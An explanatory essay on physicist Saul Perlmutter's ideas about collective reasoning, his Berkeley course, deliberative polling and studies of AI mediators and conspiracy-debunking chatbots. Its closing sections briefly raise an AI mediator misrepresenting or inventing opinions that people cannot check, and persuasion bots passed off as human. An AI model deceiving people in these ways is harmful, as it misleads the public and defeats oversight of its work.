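# Saul Perlmutter on AI, misinformation and how societies reason together

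## Who Perlmutter is and what he thinks is wrong with public reasoning

Saul Perlmutter (born 1959) is an American astrophysicist who teaches physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and holds a senior research post at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics with Brian Schmidt and Adam Riess for discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He has also spent more than a decade teaching and writing about how people reason, and since 2023 he has applied those ideas to generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. He thinks these systems could make public argument worse, and he wants their builders to aim to improve it.

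Perlmutter worries about the state of collective judgment, meaning a group's or society's ability to weigh evidence, disagree usefully and reach sound decisions together. This concern is broader than misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive) or disinformation (such content spread on purpose). A country with perfectly accurate news could still make bad decisions if its citizens never listened to anyone who might correct them.

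### The supernova measurement

Perlmutter's views on public life come fairly directly from the work that won him the Nobel Prize. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues set out to measure how much gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. They used Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that nearly all reach the same true brightness, so an observer can work out how far away one is from how bright it looks. The team expected to need about 30 very distant ones and three years. Perlmutter told the psychologist Adam Grant in *Life, the universe, and everything with Nobel laureate physicist Saul Perlmutter* (2022) that they had none after three years. They found the first after five years, and it took nine to get a large enough sample, of 42.

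The points then landed in the wrong part of the graph, where they would lie if the expansion had been speeding up for the last half of the universe's life. The team first suspected a software bug, or dust dimming the light of the supernovae, and spent seven to nine months looking for the mistake before giving talks about the result. Perlmutter told the neuroscientist David Eagleman in *How can we improve political dialog?* (2026) that by the time he believed the result, it no longer surprised him. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, in his podcast episode *Saul Perlmutter*, recalls that in 1996 Perlmutter bet him that the measurements would show there was no dark energy, the name physicists now give to whatever drives the acceleration.

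A second team, led by Schmidt, was racing to answer the same question with very similar methods. Perlmutter remembers his group leaving a telescope as the rivals arrived to use it. Each team had good reason to look for the other's errors, and he says this is much of why both could trust the result. He often returns to the story to show what he thinks opponents are for. It is a favourable case, though, because the teams were measuring the same quantity and agreed on what would count as an answer, whereas political opponents often disagree about what would count as one.

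Perlmutter was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the panel of outside experts that advises the US president, when Grant interviewed him in October 2022, and he was still a member in 2024. The work left him with modest expectations of expert advice. In *This Is Also a Time of Great Possibility and Great Capability*, an interview with Molly Galvin in the Summer 2024 issue of the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, he said that years may pass before anyone acts on a recommendation, and gave the example of an earlier council's proposal to let people buy hearing aids without going through specialists.

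### From the lunch table to the book

The teaching project began when Perlmutter noticed that scientists at the laboratory, discussing the politics of the day over lunch, sounded nothing like the politicians. One political debate that struck him was about the debt ceiling, the legal limit on how much the US government may borrow. It was not especially angry, but he missed the usual habits of scientific conversation, such as saying how sure one is of a claim. He asked himself where scientists learn these habits and could not think of a physics, chemistry or biology course that taught them. Students absorbed them over years of working beside other researchers.

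In Scientific American's *Can Scientific Thinking Save the World?*, Perlmutter remarked that a faculty meeting of physicists is not noticeably more rational than any other. So he looked for help elsewhere in the university, and found the philosopher John Campbell and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun. MacCoun had spent years trying to be an honest broker in the American arguments over drug legalization and over gay and lesbian people in the military, and had watched advocates distort the research in both. The organizers also put up a sign that asked passers-by whether they were embarrassed watching their society make decisions, and invited them to "come help save the world." About thirty people met late every Friday to work out what the course should contain, starting with 23 concepts. Berkeley had meanwhile announced a series of cross-departmental "Big Ideas" courses, and the group's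 course, "Sense and Sensibility and Science," became one of them.

Accounts differ on when this happened. In April 2026, Eagleman said the course had started about twelve years earlier, which would be 2014. Perlmutter told Galvin that the lunches took place "10 or 15 years ago". The firmest date comes from Scientific American, in which Perlmutter dates his thoughts about the debt ceiling to 2011, MacCoun recalls his own frustration that year, and the magazine reports that the three men joined forces then. The idea and the collaboration therefore date from 2011. The first class met no later than the first half of 2014, because in the summer of 2024 Galvin described Perlmutter as having taught the course for more than a decade.

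The three teachers turned the course into a book for general readers, *Third Millennium Thinking: Creating Sense in a World of Nonsense*, which came out in 2024. Most of Perlmutter's recent public appearances grew out of the book, as did the broader claim he now makes about the state of the world.

### "The problem of our generation"

He put that claim most forcefully at a public event in Sydney with the composer and comedian Tim Minchin. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize laureates meet in Sydney to discuss decision-making* (2024) and the organizers' event page, *Nobel Prize Dialogue Sydney 2024*, both give the date as 24 October 2024. According to the transcript, UNSW's *Facts, Fictions and Critical Thinking*, Perlmutter told the audience that the failure to talk to one another productively may be "the problem of our generation", and that he was hardly worried about the other big problems.

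Perlmutter argues that people now know how to do things earlier generations could not, such as feeding the planet or repairing a climate, and that they are good at solving problems once they recognize them. But they cannot agree to act while each half of a country thinks the other half is crazy. If that is right, repairing public conversation matters more than progress on any single issue, because progress on all the others depends on it. Perlmutter (2023), in *Reinventing deliberation*, an essay about using AI to help opposed groups reach agreement, had already warned that if public conversation stays deadlocked, "all solutions to problems are likely to fail".

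Perlmutter told Eagleman that any policy on a complicated matter will contain mistakes, and that the people who wrote it are badly placed to see them because everyone goes easier on evidence for what they already believe. Their opponents are better at spotting the mistakes. He also pointed out that people's beliefs are so closely tied to where they live that someone born twenty-five miles away would probably hold the opposite view, so nobody can sensibly assume that they happen to be right about everything. On this account, polarization makes politics unpleasant and also removes the people most likely to catch the errors.

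He is hopeful because he does not blame ordinary citizens. When organizers bring together a random sample of the public and give them time and access to experts, the members talk to each other far better than their leaders do. He told Galvin that it is tricky for a member of Congress to take up any idea that goes against party orthodoxy. He also blames the news, which reports each day's disasters and misses slow improvement. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses its Doomsday Clock to show how many "minutes to midnight" humanity has left. He would like to add a clock showing the "minutes to noon", because he thinks a world that everyone would be glad to live in is remarkably close. By April 2026 he was telling Eagleman that today's biggest problem is "polarization and inability to think through problems together", and that neither pandemics nor comets frighten him by comparison.

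How much of this holds up depends on what is blocking agreement. Perlmutter described the debt ceiling to Eagleman as a "cold question" about what works best. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Politicians fight over the ceiling because threatening to block an increase gives them leverage over spending, and how much a government should spend is partly a question of values. He knows that values matter. He told Galvin that fears, goals and emotions ultimately drive decisions, and he brought in a philosopher partly for that reason. But better reasoning about facts might have done little to settle the debt ceiling dispute, the example that started his project.

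Other speakers in Sydney described different obstacles. Minchin, who said he agreed with Perlmutter about everything, put much of the blame on social media algorithms that reward outrage, and on the risk that people who change their minds may lose their friends. Perlmutter can accept most of this, and his 2023 essay makes a similar complaint about platforms that live on advertising. His diagnosis is harder to apply to the obstacle described by Tawakkol Karman, the Yemeni activist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2011. *Three Nobel Laureates and Tim Minchin discuss the future of decision-making* (Holman, 2024) reports that she said Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Iran had led a counterrevolution against democracy in her region. Governments like these understand their opponents well enough and want to defeat them. Perlmutter's diagnosis fits best where people share a country and a stake in the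 outcome but have stopped listening to each other, and it is much less useful where one side gains from keeping the problem unsolved.

### The hunger example

Perlmutter usually cites hunger to show that humanity can solve huge problems. He told Eagleman that two thirds of the world went to bed hungry when he was a child, and that 8 or 9 percent do now, although the population has at least tripled. In Sydney he credited the two-thirds figure to a talk Schmidt had given earlier that evening. He was more careful with Galvin, saying only that "much of the world" had been hungry, giving 10 percent as the current figure, and adding that it had recently risen a little.

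His present-day number is sound. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and four other UN agencies estimate that 7.8 percent of the world's people, about 645 million, faced hunger in 2025, according to FAO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). That is down from 8.1 percent in 2024 and 8.6 percent in 2022.

The problem is the two-thirds figure. Lord Boyd Orr, FAO's first director-general, wrote in 1950 that "at least two-thirds of mankind" lived with malnutrition and actual hunger. Poleman, a Cornell food economist, quotes this claim in *Global Hunger* (1997), which examines the official methods. The surveys of that period compared a country's average food supply with its average need. If the supply fell short, the analysts counted the entire population as badly nourished, including rich households. They also tended to underestimate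 harvests and overestimate how much food people require, and both errors raised the count.

FAO's *Third World Food Survey* (1963), which uses data from the late 1950s, about when Perlmutter was born, is a better starting point. It gave a narrow estimate of people who did not get enough calories and a wide one that also included people with poor diets. Today's statistics also come in narrow and wide versions, though the definitions have changed.

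| Measure | Late 1950s | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: too little food | 10–15% | 7.8% |
| Wide: hunger, malnutrition or both (1950s); moderate or severe food insecurity (2025) | up to 50% | 25.8% |

Perlmutter compares an early figure from a wide measure of hunger with a later one from a narrow measure, which makes the fall look far steeper than it was. By the narrow measure, the share of people who are hungry has dropped by between a fifth and a half. The number of hungry people has probably gone up, since 10 to 15 percent of the three billion people alive in 1960 is only 300 to 450 million.

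Even these comparisons are shaky. Poleman thought that the decline in the official estimates up to the 1990s came only from changes in method. He showed that when FAO raised its assumed minimum energy need from 1.2 to 1.4 times the body's resting rate, the number of people counted as hungry rose from 335 million to 494 million. Later UN figures point to a real fall, from 23.3 percent of people in developing regions in 1990–92 to 12.9 percent in 2014–16. The advocacy group Food First, which quotes these figures in *The True Extent of Hunger*, disputes how the UN measures hunger and cites analyses estimating that half the world is hungry.

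A more defensible version of Perlmutter's point is that, on the narrow measure, farmers and traders now feed roughly five billion more people than they did in 1960. World population has grown about 2.7-fold since then. Feeding that many more people is an enormous achievement, and it supports what he says about capability.

It gives less support to the other half of his argument. He told Galvin that successes on this scale happen only when people work well together, yet much of this one took place during the Cold War, when the rival blocs could barely talk to each other. Cooperation among agronomists, aid agencies and governments with a shared interest seems to have been enough, without the public first having to learn to disagree well. The current threats to progress fit his argument better. FAO lists extreme weather, the 2026 conflict in the Middle East and cuts in aid, and the last two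 are political failures.

### What he has said about AI, and in what form

Perlmutter regards AI as one of the tools that people should now use to address this last problem. He has made few statements about it, mostly in answer to interviewers' questions, and only the first item below is something he wrote himself. The list includes two occasions when other people made the remarks about AI, because readers could easily credit those remarks to him by mistake.

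- **5 June 2023, his own text.** Perlmutter wrote "Reinventing deliberation" for the *AI Anthology*, a collection of essays that Eric Horvitz edited and Microsoft hosts.
- **2024, edited transcript.** In the joint interview with Scientific American, the comment that programs such as ChatGPT go wrong by not giving their sources is Campbell's.
- **Summer 2024, published interview.** Perlmutter told Galvin that AI helps him program in computer languages he would otherwise have avoided, and should help scientists talk across specialties. His worry was automation without the safety engineering that goes into a car's brakes: people need to know how a system could fail, what the warning signs are and what the fallback is.
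- **24 October 2024, transcript and press report.** In the UNSW transcript it is Minchin who names AI, as a problem that needs a global solution. Holman also quotes Owen Gaffney of Nobel Prize Outreach on its risks and opportunities. Perlmutter spoke only of technologies that let people talk across great distances.
- **6 April 2026, transcript.** Perlmutter told Eagleman that AI researchers should build systems that help everyone "deal with reality", and that chatbots should stay recognizably non-human so that people can talk to them without their pride getting involved. He added that others could use the same tools to make trouble. The transcript looks machine-made (it spells his name "Pearl Mutter"), so its exact wording deserves some caution.

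## Whether scientific habits of mind can repair public judgment

AI was a late addition to Perlmutter's plans. His main remedy for poor public reasoning is to teach everyone the habits that scientists learn by working together, and to give people chances to use them. *Can Scientific Thinking and Cross-Disciplinarity Save the World?* (Skuse, 2024) reports a talk Perlmutter gave that July in Lindau, the German town where Nobel laureates meet young researchers every year. He said that scientists have long felt a duty to explain their results to the public, but have taken explaining how science works less seriously.

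### The habits he wants taught

Perlmutter usually begins with probabilistic thinking, which means holding factual beliefs with a stated degree of confidence instead of treating them as true or false. In Sydney he described two politicians with health care plans. One guarantees that the plan will work, while the other is 78 percent confident and promises to keep checking and to fix whatever goes wrong. According to the UNSW transcript, he wants voters to prefer the second "because you know the other one is just making it up." He also thinks that people who pride themselves on knowing how sure to be can give up a belief without feeling defeated.

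Perlmutter told Eagleman that health officials missed a chance to use this habit early in the COVID-19 pandemic, though he added that he would have done worse in their place. They announced rules with more confidence than they had, and lost trust when they changed them. He would have told the public that the country was in a football game against the virus and that officials would call a new play every few weeks. People already think in odds when they watch sport, so he doubts the idea is too hard for them.

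When people state how confident they are in their predictions, others can check whether that confidence was justified. If a commentator makes 200 predictions in a year, is 90 percent confident of each, and judges her confidence well, about 180 will come true and 20 will fail. For independent predictions, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4, so anything from 12 to 28 failures would be unremarkable. Sixty failures would mean that she was right only 70 percent of the time and had been overconfident, while no failures would mean that she had been underconfident. Perlmutter similarly says that people who are 90 percent confident should expect to change their minds one time in ten. The arithmetic also supports his claim that every complicated policy contains mistakes. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten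 are right is only about 35 percent.

It also shows what the health-care story lacks. One plan's success or failure is very weak evidence of whether 78 percent was the right figure, and a politician could make that number up too. Voters would need a long record of predictions and some agreement beforehand on what counts as a plan "working".

Several of the other habits guard against people's tendency to find patterns in random events. Students learn to weigh false positives (accepting a pattern that is not real) against false negatives (missing one that is). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. For example, a smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect every fire will also go off for burnt toast. Perlmutter told Kiran, Qian and Krishnapura (2022), in *Science and Society*, about a false positive in his own research. His group once thought it had detected the birth of a pulsar,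 the spinning remnant of an exploded star, along with what would have been the first known planet outside our solar system. Neither was real, and the group had to retract a paper from *Nature*.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes and to doubt the rest. MacCoun gave an example from his own work in the joint interview with Scientific American. He had published a review concluding that removing criminal penalties for drugs does not increase their use. Then he looked at Italy, where drug-related deaths fell after the government restored penalties in 1990 and rose again after it dropped them in 1993. He disliked this result, so he also checked Spain, which had decriminalized drugs and never restored penalties, and Germany, which had not decriminalized them in those years. Deaths followed the same pattern in all three countries, so Italy's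 changes in penalties were probably not the cause. MacCoun thinks he reached the right answer, but he admits that he checked further only because the Italian data contradicted his view.

Perlmutter told Galvin that particle physicists found evidence in recent decades that they stopped looking for errors once they got the number they expected. In blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have finished looking. For instance, a team might have its software add a secret number to the answer. The researchers then fix bugs and decide which data to throw out without knowing which choices favor the result they hope for. Once they have committed to their choices, they remove the secret number and accept what they find. Blind analysis would be hard to copy in politics, since people can usually tell which side an argument helps as soon as they hear it.

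Perlmutter values opponents for the errors they find, and blind analysis does not remove the need for them. He has noticed that even scientists can lose their opponents. He pushed for cosmologists to share their software openly, and told Galvin that this worked so well that everyone sometimes ends up in the same group. When one program dominates, there is no competing program to check it against.

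The last habit is persistence. Perlmutter asks students to name the second-longest time they have ever spent on a problem (to exclude the one time they became obsessed). Some say hours and others a few days, but he thinks a good problem can take months, years or decades. He says scientists keep fooling themselves into believing they can solve a problem until they actually solve it. This is in tension with the advice not to fool oneself. Johann Frick, a philosopher who has taught the course with him, told Kiran and colleagues that researchers deciding when to stop should compare what they would lose by pursuing a dead end with what they would lose by abandoning a problem they could have solved, and remember that a failed attempt can still save other people time.

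### Schools, clubs and random samples

The Berkeley course has spread to Harvard, the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Chicago. *A new Big Problems course offers scientific thinking to improve decision-making* (Steimer, 2024) describes the Chicago version, which concentrates on how people reason about political issues. The homework at Berkeley includes attempting difficult conversations with friends or family, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Balanced Approach* (2026).

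Perlmutter wants to reach people earlier. The Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science centre, has worked with Nobel Prize Outreach on a version for pupils aged 14 to 18. Its six units run from evidence and scientific models, through cause, uncertainty and cognitive bias, to making decisions as a group. Teachers tried out the units over three years, and the centre is now looking for more teachers to pilot the published ones, according to its *Scientific Thinking for All*. In Sydney, Perlmutter said he had also been talking to the OECD and UNESCO and had a "quixotic" hope that schools all over the world would teach this as standard within 15 or 20 years. He told Eagleman he would give up some of the physics, chemistry and biology that schools now teach to make room for it.

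He also objects to school debating, where students must take a position and stick to it whatever they hear. He would like schools to set up deliberation societies, whose members try to work out an answer they can all accept. For adults, he has imagined a television game show in which pairs of people who disagree interview experts together until they reach a common conclusion.

His most developed proposal for institutions is deliberative polling, which others invented and have used for decades. It is one form of the random-sample meetings that make him hopeful about ordinary citizens. Organizers first ask a random sample of people for their opinions. The participants then talk in small groups, list what they do not know, and put their questions to experts who may disagree with one another. After more discussion, the organizers ask for their opinions again. Because the sample is random, the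 final answers should show what the whole population would think if it had the same chance to learn.

Perlmutter also likes the method because it divides the work sensibly. At the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit, a meeting on misinformation in Washington, he said that scientists know something about the facts but "are not the experts in the values" that people must then weigh. In Rev's *Nobel Prize Summit 2023 Transcript* (2023), he also looks forward to a deliberative poll that the organizers planned to run there the next day.

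### Does teaching people to reason better help?

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the Berkeley course or its school version, which is odd after more than a decade, given that the course is about testing one's beliefs. Kiran and colleagues quote students who feel better equipped to question what they read, but students can feel this without reasoning any better.

The nearest evidence comes from a similar course elsewhere. *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking* (2015) describes a class that covered logical fallacies, pseudoscience and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Tests before and after the class showed that its students improved in critical thinking and became more willing to engage with theories such as evolution, while students in a traditional science course did not. CIC's *Digest No. 07* (2020), written for leaders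 of American independent colleges, draws a similar lesson from another study, that students learn to tell science from nonsense when they are taught to explicitly and that a general research-methods course is not enough. Both results support Perlmutter's decision to teach these habits directly, but they don't show that graduates argue better about politics, as he hopes they will.

There is reason to fear that people who learn scientific habits of mind might argue worse. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants, and clever people may be better at it. Dan Kahan of Yale and colleagues tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers to interpret. When the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash, people with stronger number skills were more likely to read it correctly. When the same figures were about whether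 a handgun ban reduced crime, those skills helped mainly if the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most.

Later findings are mixed. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) reports a similar pattern in attitudes to immigration, where people who knew more held more polarized views, although the researchers did not test why. But in 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Perlmutter also teaches more than number skills. He wants students to doubt their own conclusions first, which a numeracy test does not measure. The danger is that they will doubt only other people's conclusions, as MacCoun, who helped design the course, did with the Italian data.

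Perlmutter told Eagleman that his own account of scientists is "aspirational", and that individual scientists fall into confirmation bias all the time. They rely on a culture to correct them, one in which other people check their work and they can take pride in finding a mistake. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who has also taught the course, told Kiran and colleagues that people mostly avoid overconfidence by joining groups and institutions that make them question themselves. At the 2023 summit, the philosopher Åsa Wikforss said that a researcher working alone "will do all sorts of crazy things" because nobody is there to object.

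This answers the charge that scientists are as biased as anyone else. But if the checking comes from the group, the course is useful mainly to students who go on to meet people who will challenge them, in places that reward them for listening. MacCoun thinks not everyone needs to be involved. He cites research by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and others suggesting that cooperative people can thrive and attract others like them once enough of them find each other. Wikforss was less hopeful about public life, where she said the conditions that make science work "won't be there".

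### Whether the fault lies in what people are fed

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, gave the closing speech that day, right after Perlmutter's panel. She asked the audience to talk about disinformation instead of misinformation, because she thinks the real problem is "power and money" using the information system to manipulate the public. She had been a target herself, at one point receiving 90 hate messages an hour. The National Academies' *Seeking Truth* (2023), the official account of the session, records her call for legislation like the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. She also wanted to stop technology companies from profiting by tracking their users.

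Perlmutter's panel had been gentler. He said that fighting misinformation would be a long process with many failed attempts. The official account credits this remark to his fellow panellist Richard Roberts, but the transcript attributes it to Perlmutter. The moderator, Sudip Parikh, asked whether Perlmutter's supernova work would have been harder if people had been spreading disinformation about it, and pointed out that "there's an active combatant here". Perlmutter replied that one advantage of cosmology is that almost nobody has a political position on whether the universe is slowing down. This is true, but he did not address Parikh's point about the combatant.

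Minchin, who blames social media algorithms, told the Sydney audience that people had hoped these platforms would bring them closer together. He thinks they did the opposite by amplifying the extremes and drowning out the moderate majority. He wants to keep the benefits and remove whatever rewards outrage, which he conceded might sound like suppressing free speech. He also wants schools to teach critical thinking.

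In *How Do We Preserve Trust in Science in the Age of AI?*, Mihai (2024) reports that Schmidt, Perlmutter's former rival, predicted that within a couple of years there would be so much generated text, video and imagery that people could not tell real from false. Schmidt proposes a digital record of which person or organization stands behind each item. Good habits of mind cannot replace such a record, because someone looking at a perfect fake can only become less sure of everything, including what is true. But the record is only useful to people who care enough to check it.

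The main question is whether public judgment fails because people reason badly or because of what they are shown and who profits from it. Ressa's own evidence supports both explanations. She cited a 2018 MIT study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral for the claim that lies travel six times faster than facts. Twitter made sharing easy, but the researchers found that false news spread faster there mainly because people chose to share it, and that automated accounts did not explain the difference.

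*The Fake News Effect* (2020) gets closer to separating the two causes. In its experiment, people answered a factual question with the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether it came from a reliable source. Since they had thought both equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. They still put too much trust in messages that favoured their party. So bias does not depend on a diet of unreliable news, which supports Perlmutter. But the paper also argues that information limits how far people can bend their beliefs, and that precise information would leave them less polarized. That supports Ressa and Schmidt, because a flood of vague or doubtful material lets bias distort beliefs further.

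Deliberative polling has the strongest results of anything Perlmutter recommends. For "America in One Room" in 2019, James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the method, and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. The researchers compared them with a control group that stayed at home. The participants' policy views moved closer together across party lines, and they disliked the other party less. About a year later they also voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attributed to greater interest in politics.

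Perlmutter can fairly cite this result as proof that ordinary people are able to reason together. It is weaker support for his curriculum, because nobody had to teach the participants about false positives or blind analysis first. Instead, the organizers changed the setting by supplying balanced briefings and access to experts, and by giving people who disagreed a reason to listen to each other. Ressa could also cite the result, since the participants had spent a weekend with better information than they usually get on their phones.

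The two laureates disagree less about the remedies than about which should come first. Ressa said that education is the long-term answer and legislation the medium-term one. Perlmutter's timetable for schools fits this, as pupils who start such a course in 15 or 20 years will not be voting in large numbers until the 2040s. Regulation could come sooner, and nothing he has said rules it out. Ressa's order makes more sense where a government or a company is spreading the falsehoods, because those responsible will not stop while a generation grows up. Deliberative polls could start at once, but each one reaches only a few hundred people.

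## Whether AI can help people who disagree

Software can reach far more people than a deliberative poll. Perlmutter's June 2023 essay "Reinventing deliberation," still his fullest statement on AI, proposes using generative AI to get opposed groups talking productively. This is a form of AI mediation, the use of AI to help people who disagree understand one another or find common ground. He wrote the essay six months after ChatGPT's release, when there was little evidence on whether this would work. Trials since then suggest that AI can help small groups agree, but also that it can spread false beliefs about as well as it corrects them.

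### The argument of the essay

Perlmutter says generative AI is good at wording a text so that different audiences will understand and accept it. Someone could use this ability to draw people into political extremes, he says, but an AI could also use it to explain each side to the other and suggest compromises.

He then asks why this should go better than social media did. Platforms presumably tuned their algorithms to keep people on the site so they would click on more ads, and anger is good at keeping them there. He thinks something warm and constructive might excite people just as much. Developers already adjust their models according to how people respond, and he suggests using this stage of training to reward good will instead of outrage.

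He sees two main ways this could spread. In the more optimistic one, companies, social groups and countries that use such AI do so well that everyone else copies them. The other is regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act asks platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Auditors could use simple indices to measure whether polarization is rising, or how far people share an understanding of what is at stake. Platforms would then have a reason to train their AI to improve the scores.

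Perlmutter calls these routes experiments. They might never catch on, or they might produce apparent harmony that is really a "distorted consensus around a misunderstanding of reality." He therefore wants representative citizens to oversee both the experiments and the indices. He tells people uneasy about experimenting on society that such experiments are already happening, and that the open question is who sets the terms.

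The optimistic route seems the weakest part of his argument. By his own account, outrage prevailed because it was profitable. A company that uses AI to help its staff make decisions keeps the benefit, but a platform that calms a national argument shares the benefit with everyone and may lose advertising. Regulation fits public debate better, although it is less certain that the platforms caused the damage. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* describes the findings on whether their algorithms worsen polarization as mixed. It also cites the largest attempt so far to build the opposite kind of system, Community Notes on X, which shows readers a correction only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful.

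### AI as a mediator

The best-known test of AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the experiment in 2024, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses its results and limits.

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts a set of group statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The software uses these predictions to simulate an election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticize the winner, and the software writes a revised set. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

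One way to count the votes is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five people rank the drafts A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Draft C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins although only one person ranked it first. If three people had ranked A first, A would have won however much the other two disliked it. When the researchers examined the system's components, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people liked.

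Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements, and their groups were less divided afterward. The results held in a representative British sample. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion, but after the critiques the machine gave minority views extra weight.

The machine does not check facts, so if the members of a group share a mistake, it could write them an excellent statement of that mistake. Perlmutter fears this kind of distorted consensus, but it would count as a success on an index of polarization. Any index would therefore have to measure accuracy as well as agreement, and someone would have to decide what is accurate.

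A later trial gives weaker support. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47.3 percent of disputes ended in deadlock with an AI mediator, compared with 54.3 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one. But only 59 disputes had no mediator, and in groups of about that size a seven-point gap is about four disputes, which chance could easily produce. The human mediators did no better than no mediator, so the AI's advantage over them may not mean much.

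*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the essay's idea of rewording. During online arguments about a divisive issue, an AI assistant suggested to one person how to phrase the next message, and that person could accept, change or ignore the suggestion. The partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents have their say, though neither changed position on the policy. This result suits Perlmutter, who wants opponents to keep talking while they continue to disagree.

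However, an AI assistant can only improve a conversation if people start one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that earlier trials mostly studied people the researchers had paired up, whereas outside those trials people who feel unheard can leave.

A chatbot might stand in for the missing opponent. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot played a Democrat or a Republican, and it reduced polarization when it broke the stereotype, for instance by agreeing with someone from the other party. But in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay, and overall the chatbot improved their feelings about the other side no more than the essay did.

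### Who would check the mediator

Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include larger numbers of people. A thousand residents could split into 100 groups of ten, and the machine could look for agreement within each group, then within clusters of ten groups, and finally among the clusters. This is still a proposal, but it would let people inspect the statements at each level. That would be useful because nobody can easily read a thousand opinions to check whether an AI has summarized them fairly or made some up.

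That problem gives practical meaning to the end of Perlmutter's essay, where he says that rapid progress in AI has raised concerns about misalignment, the possibility that an AI's goals differ from ours. He says this too will demand "yet more powerful collective thinking among us humans," but leaves the subject for another time. He wants AI to improve collective thinking, and also wants that thinking to keep AI under control. This works as long as people can check what the mediator does, as five people can when they read a statement about their own opinions. A thousand people might be relying on the system they were supposed to check.

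Perlmutter's answer is citizen oversight. He relies on it to catch the failures of everything else he proposes, but it is the least developed part of his plan, and there is little experience with it. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the teams shared assumptions they rarely discussed. Moats and Ganguly suggest that better forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation.

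### Whether pride gets in the way

When he spoke to Eagleman in April 2026, Perlmutter was more interested in one person talking to a chatbot. He cited a study in which conspiracy theorists became more open to being wrong after a short conversation with a chatbot. He thought this worked because the situation was calm and people "didn't feel any ego involved." Eagleman agreed, adding that nobody gains status by impressing a bot. This is why Perlmutter wants bots to stay clearly non-human.

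In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by 20 percent on average, which would take someone from 80 percent sure to 64 percent sure. Nieman Lab reports that the effect had not faded two months later. A fact-check of a sample of the AI's claims found 99 percent of them true, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Perlmutter's description of the study, that people became more open to being wrong, is about right.

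His explanation, that pride keeps people from conceding to other humans, has held up less well. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 955 people. Everyone talked to an AI, but the researchers told some of them that it was an expert, and 45 percent of those people wrote comments showing that they took it for a human. If pride were the obstacle, people who were told it was an AI should have conceded more. Instead, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 regardless of what people were told.

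In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected pride to matter more when the subject was personal. They recruited British and American people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. People also found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their self-image, the opposite of what Perlmutter's explanation predicts. The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most trusting people in that group. Even so, the results show little sign that talking to a machine spares people's pride.

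Some evidence supports his view. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who thought they had debated a human. But the researchers warn that this is only a correlation, because people may have decided whether their opponent was an AI after seeing how the debate went.

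Facts seem to explain the effect more than pride does. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways, with 1,297 people, and the effect mostly persisted. ADL, the American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, summarizes that research as showing that the effect comes mainly from the factual content. Perlmutter's view about calm has stronger support. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* found that evidence and a respectful tone both made British and American participants more open to other views, while it made no difference whether the argument came from someone in their own party.

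All of these experiments involved strangers, so pride may still matter a great deal in an argument with a relative. But the experiments weaken the case for using openly non-human bots to persuade people. Honesty is a better reason to disclose that a bot isn't human. If Ballot and colleagues are right, anyone using a bot to change minds has something to gain by passing it off as a person.

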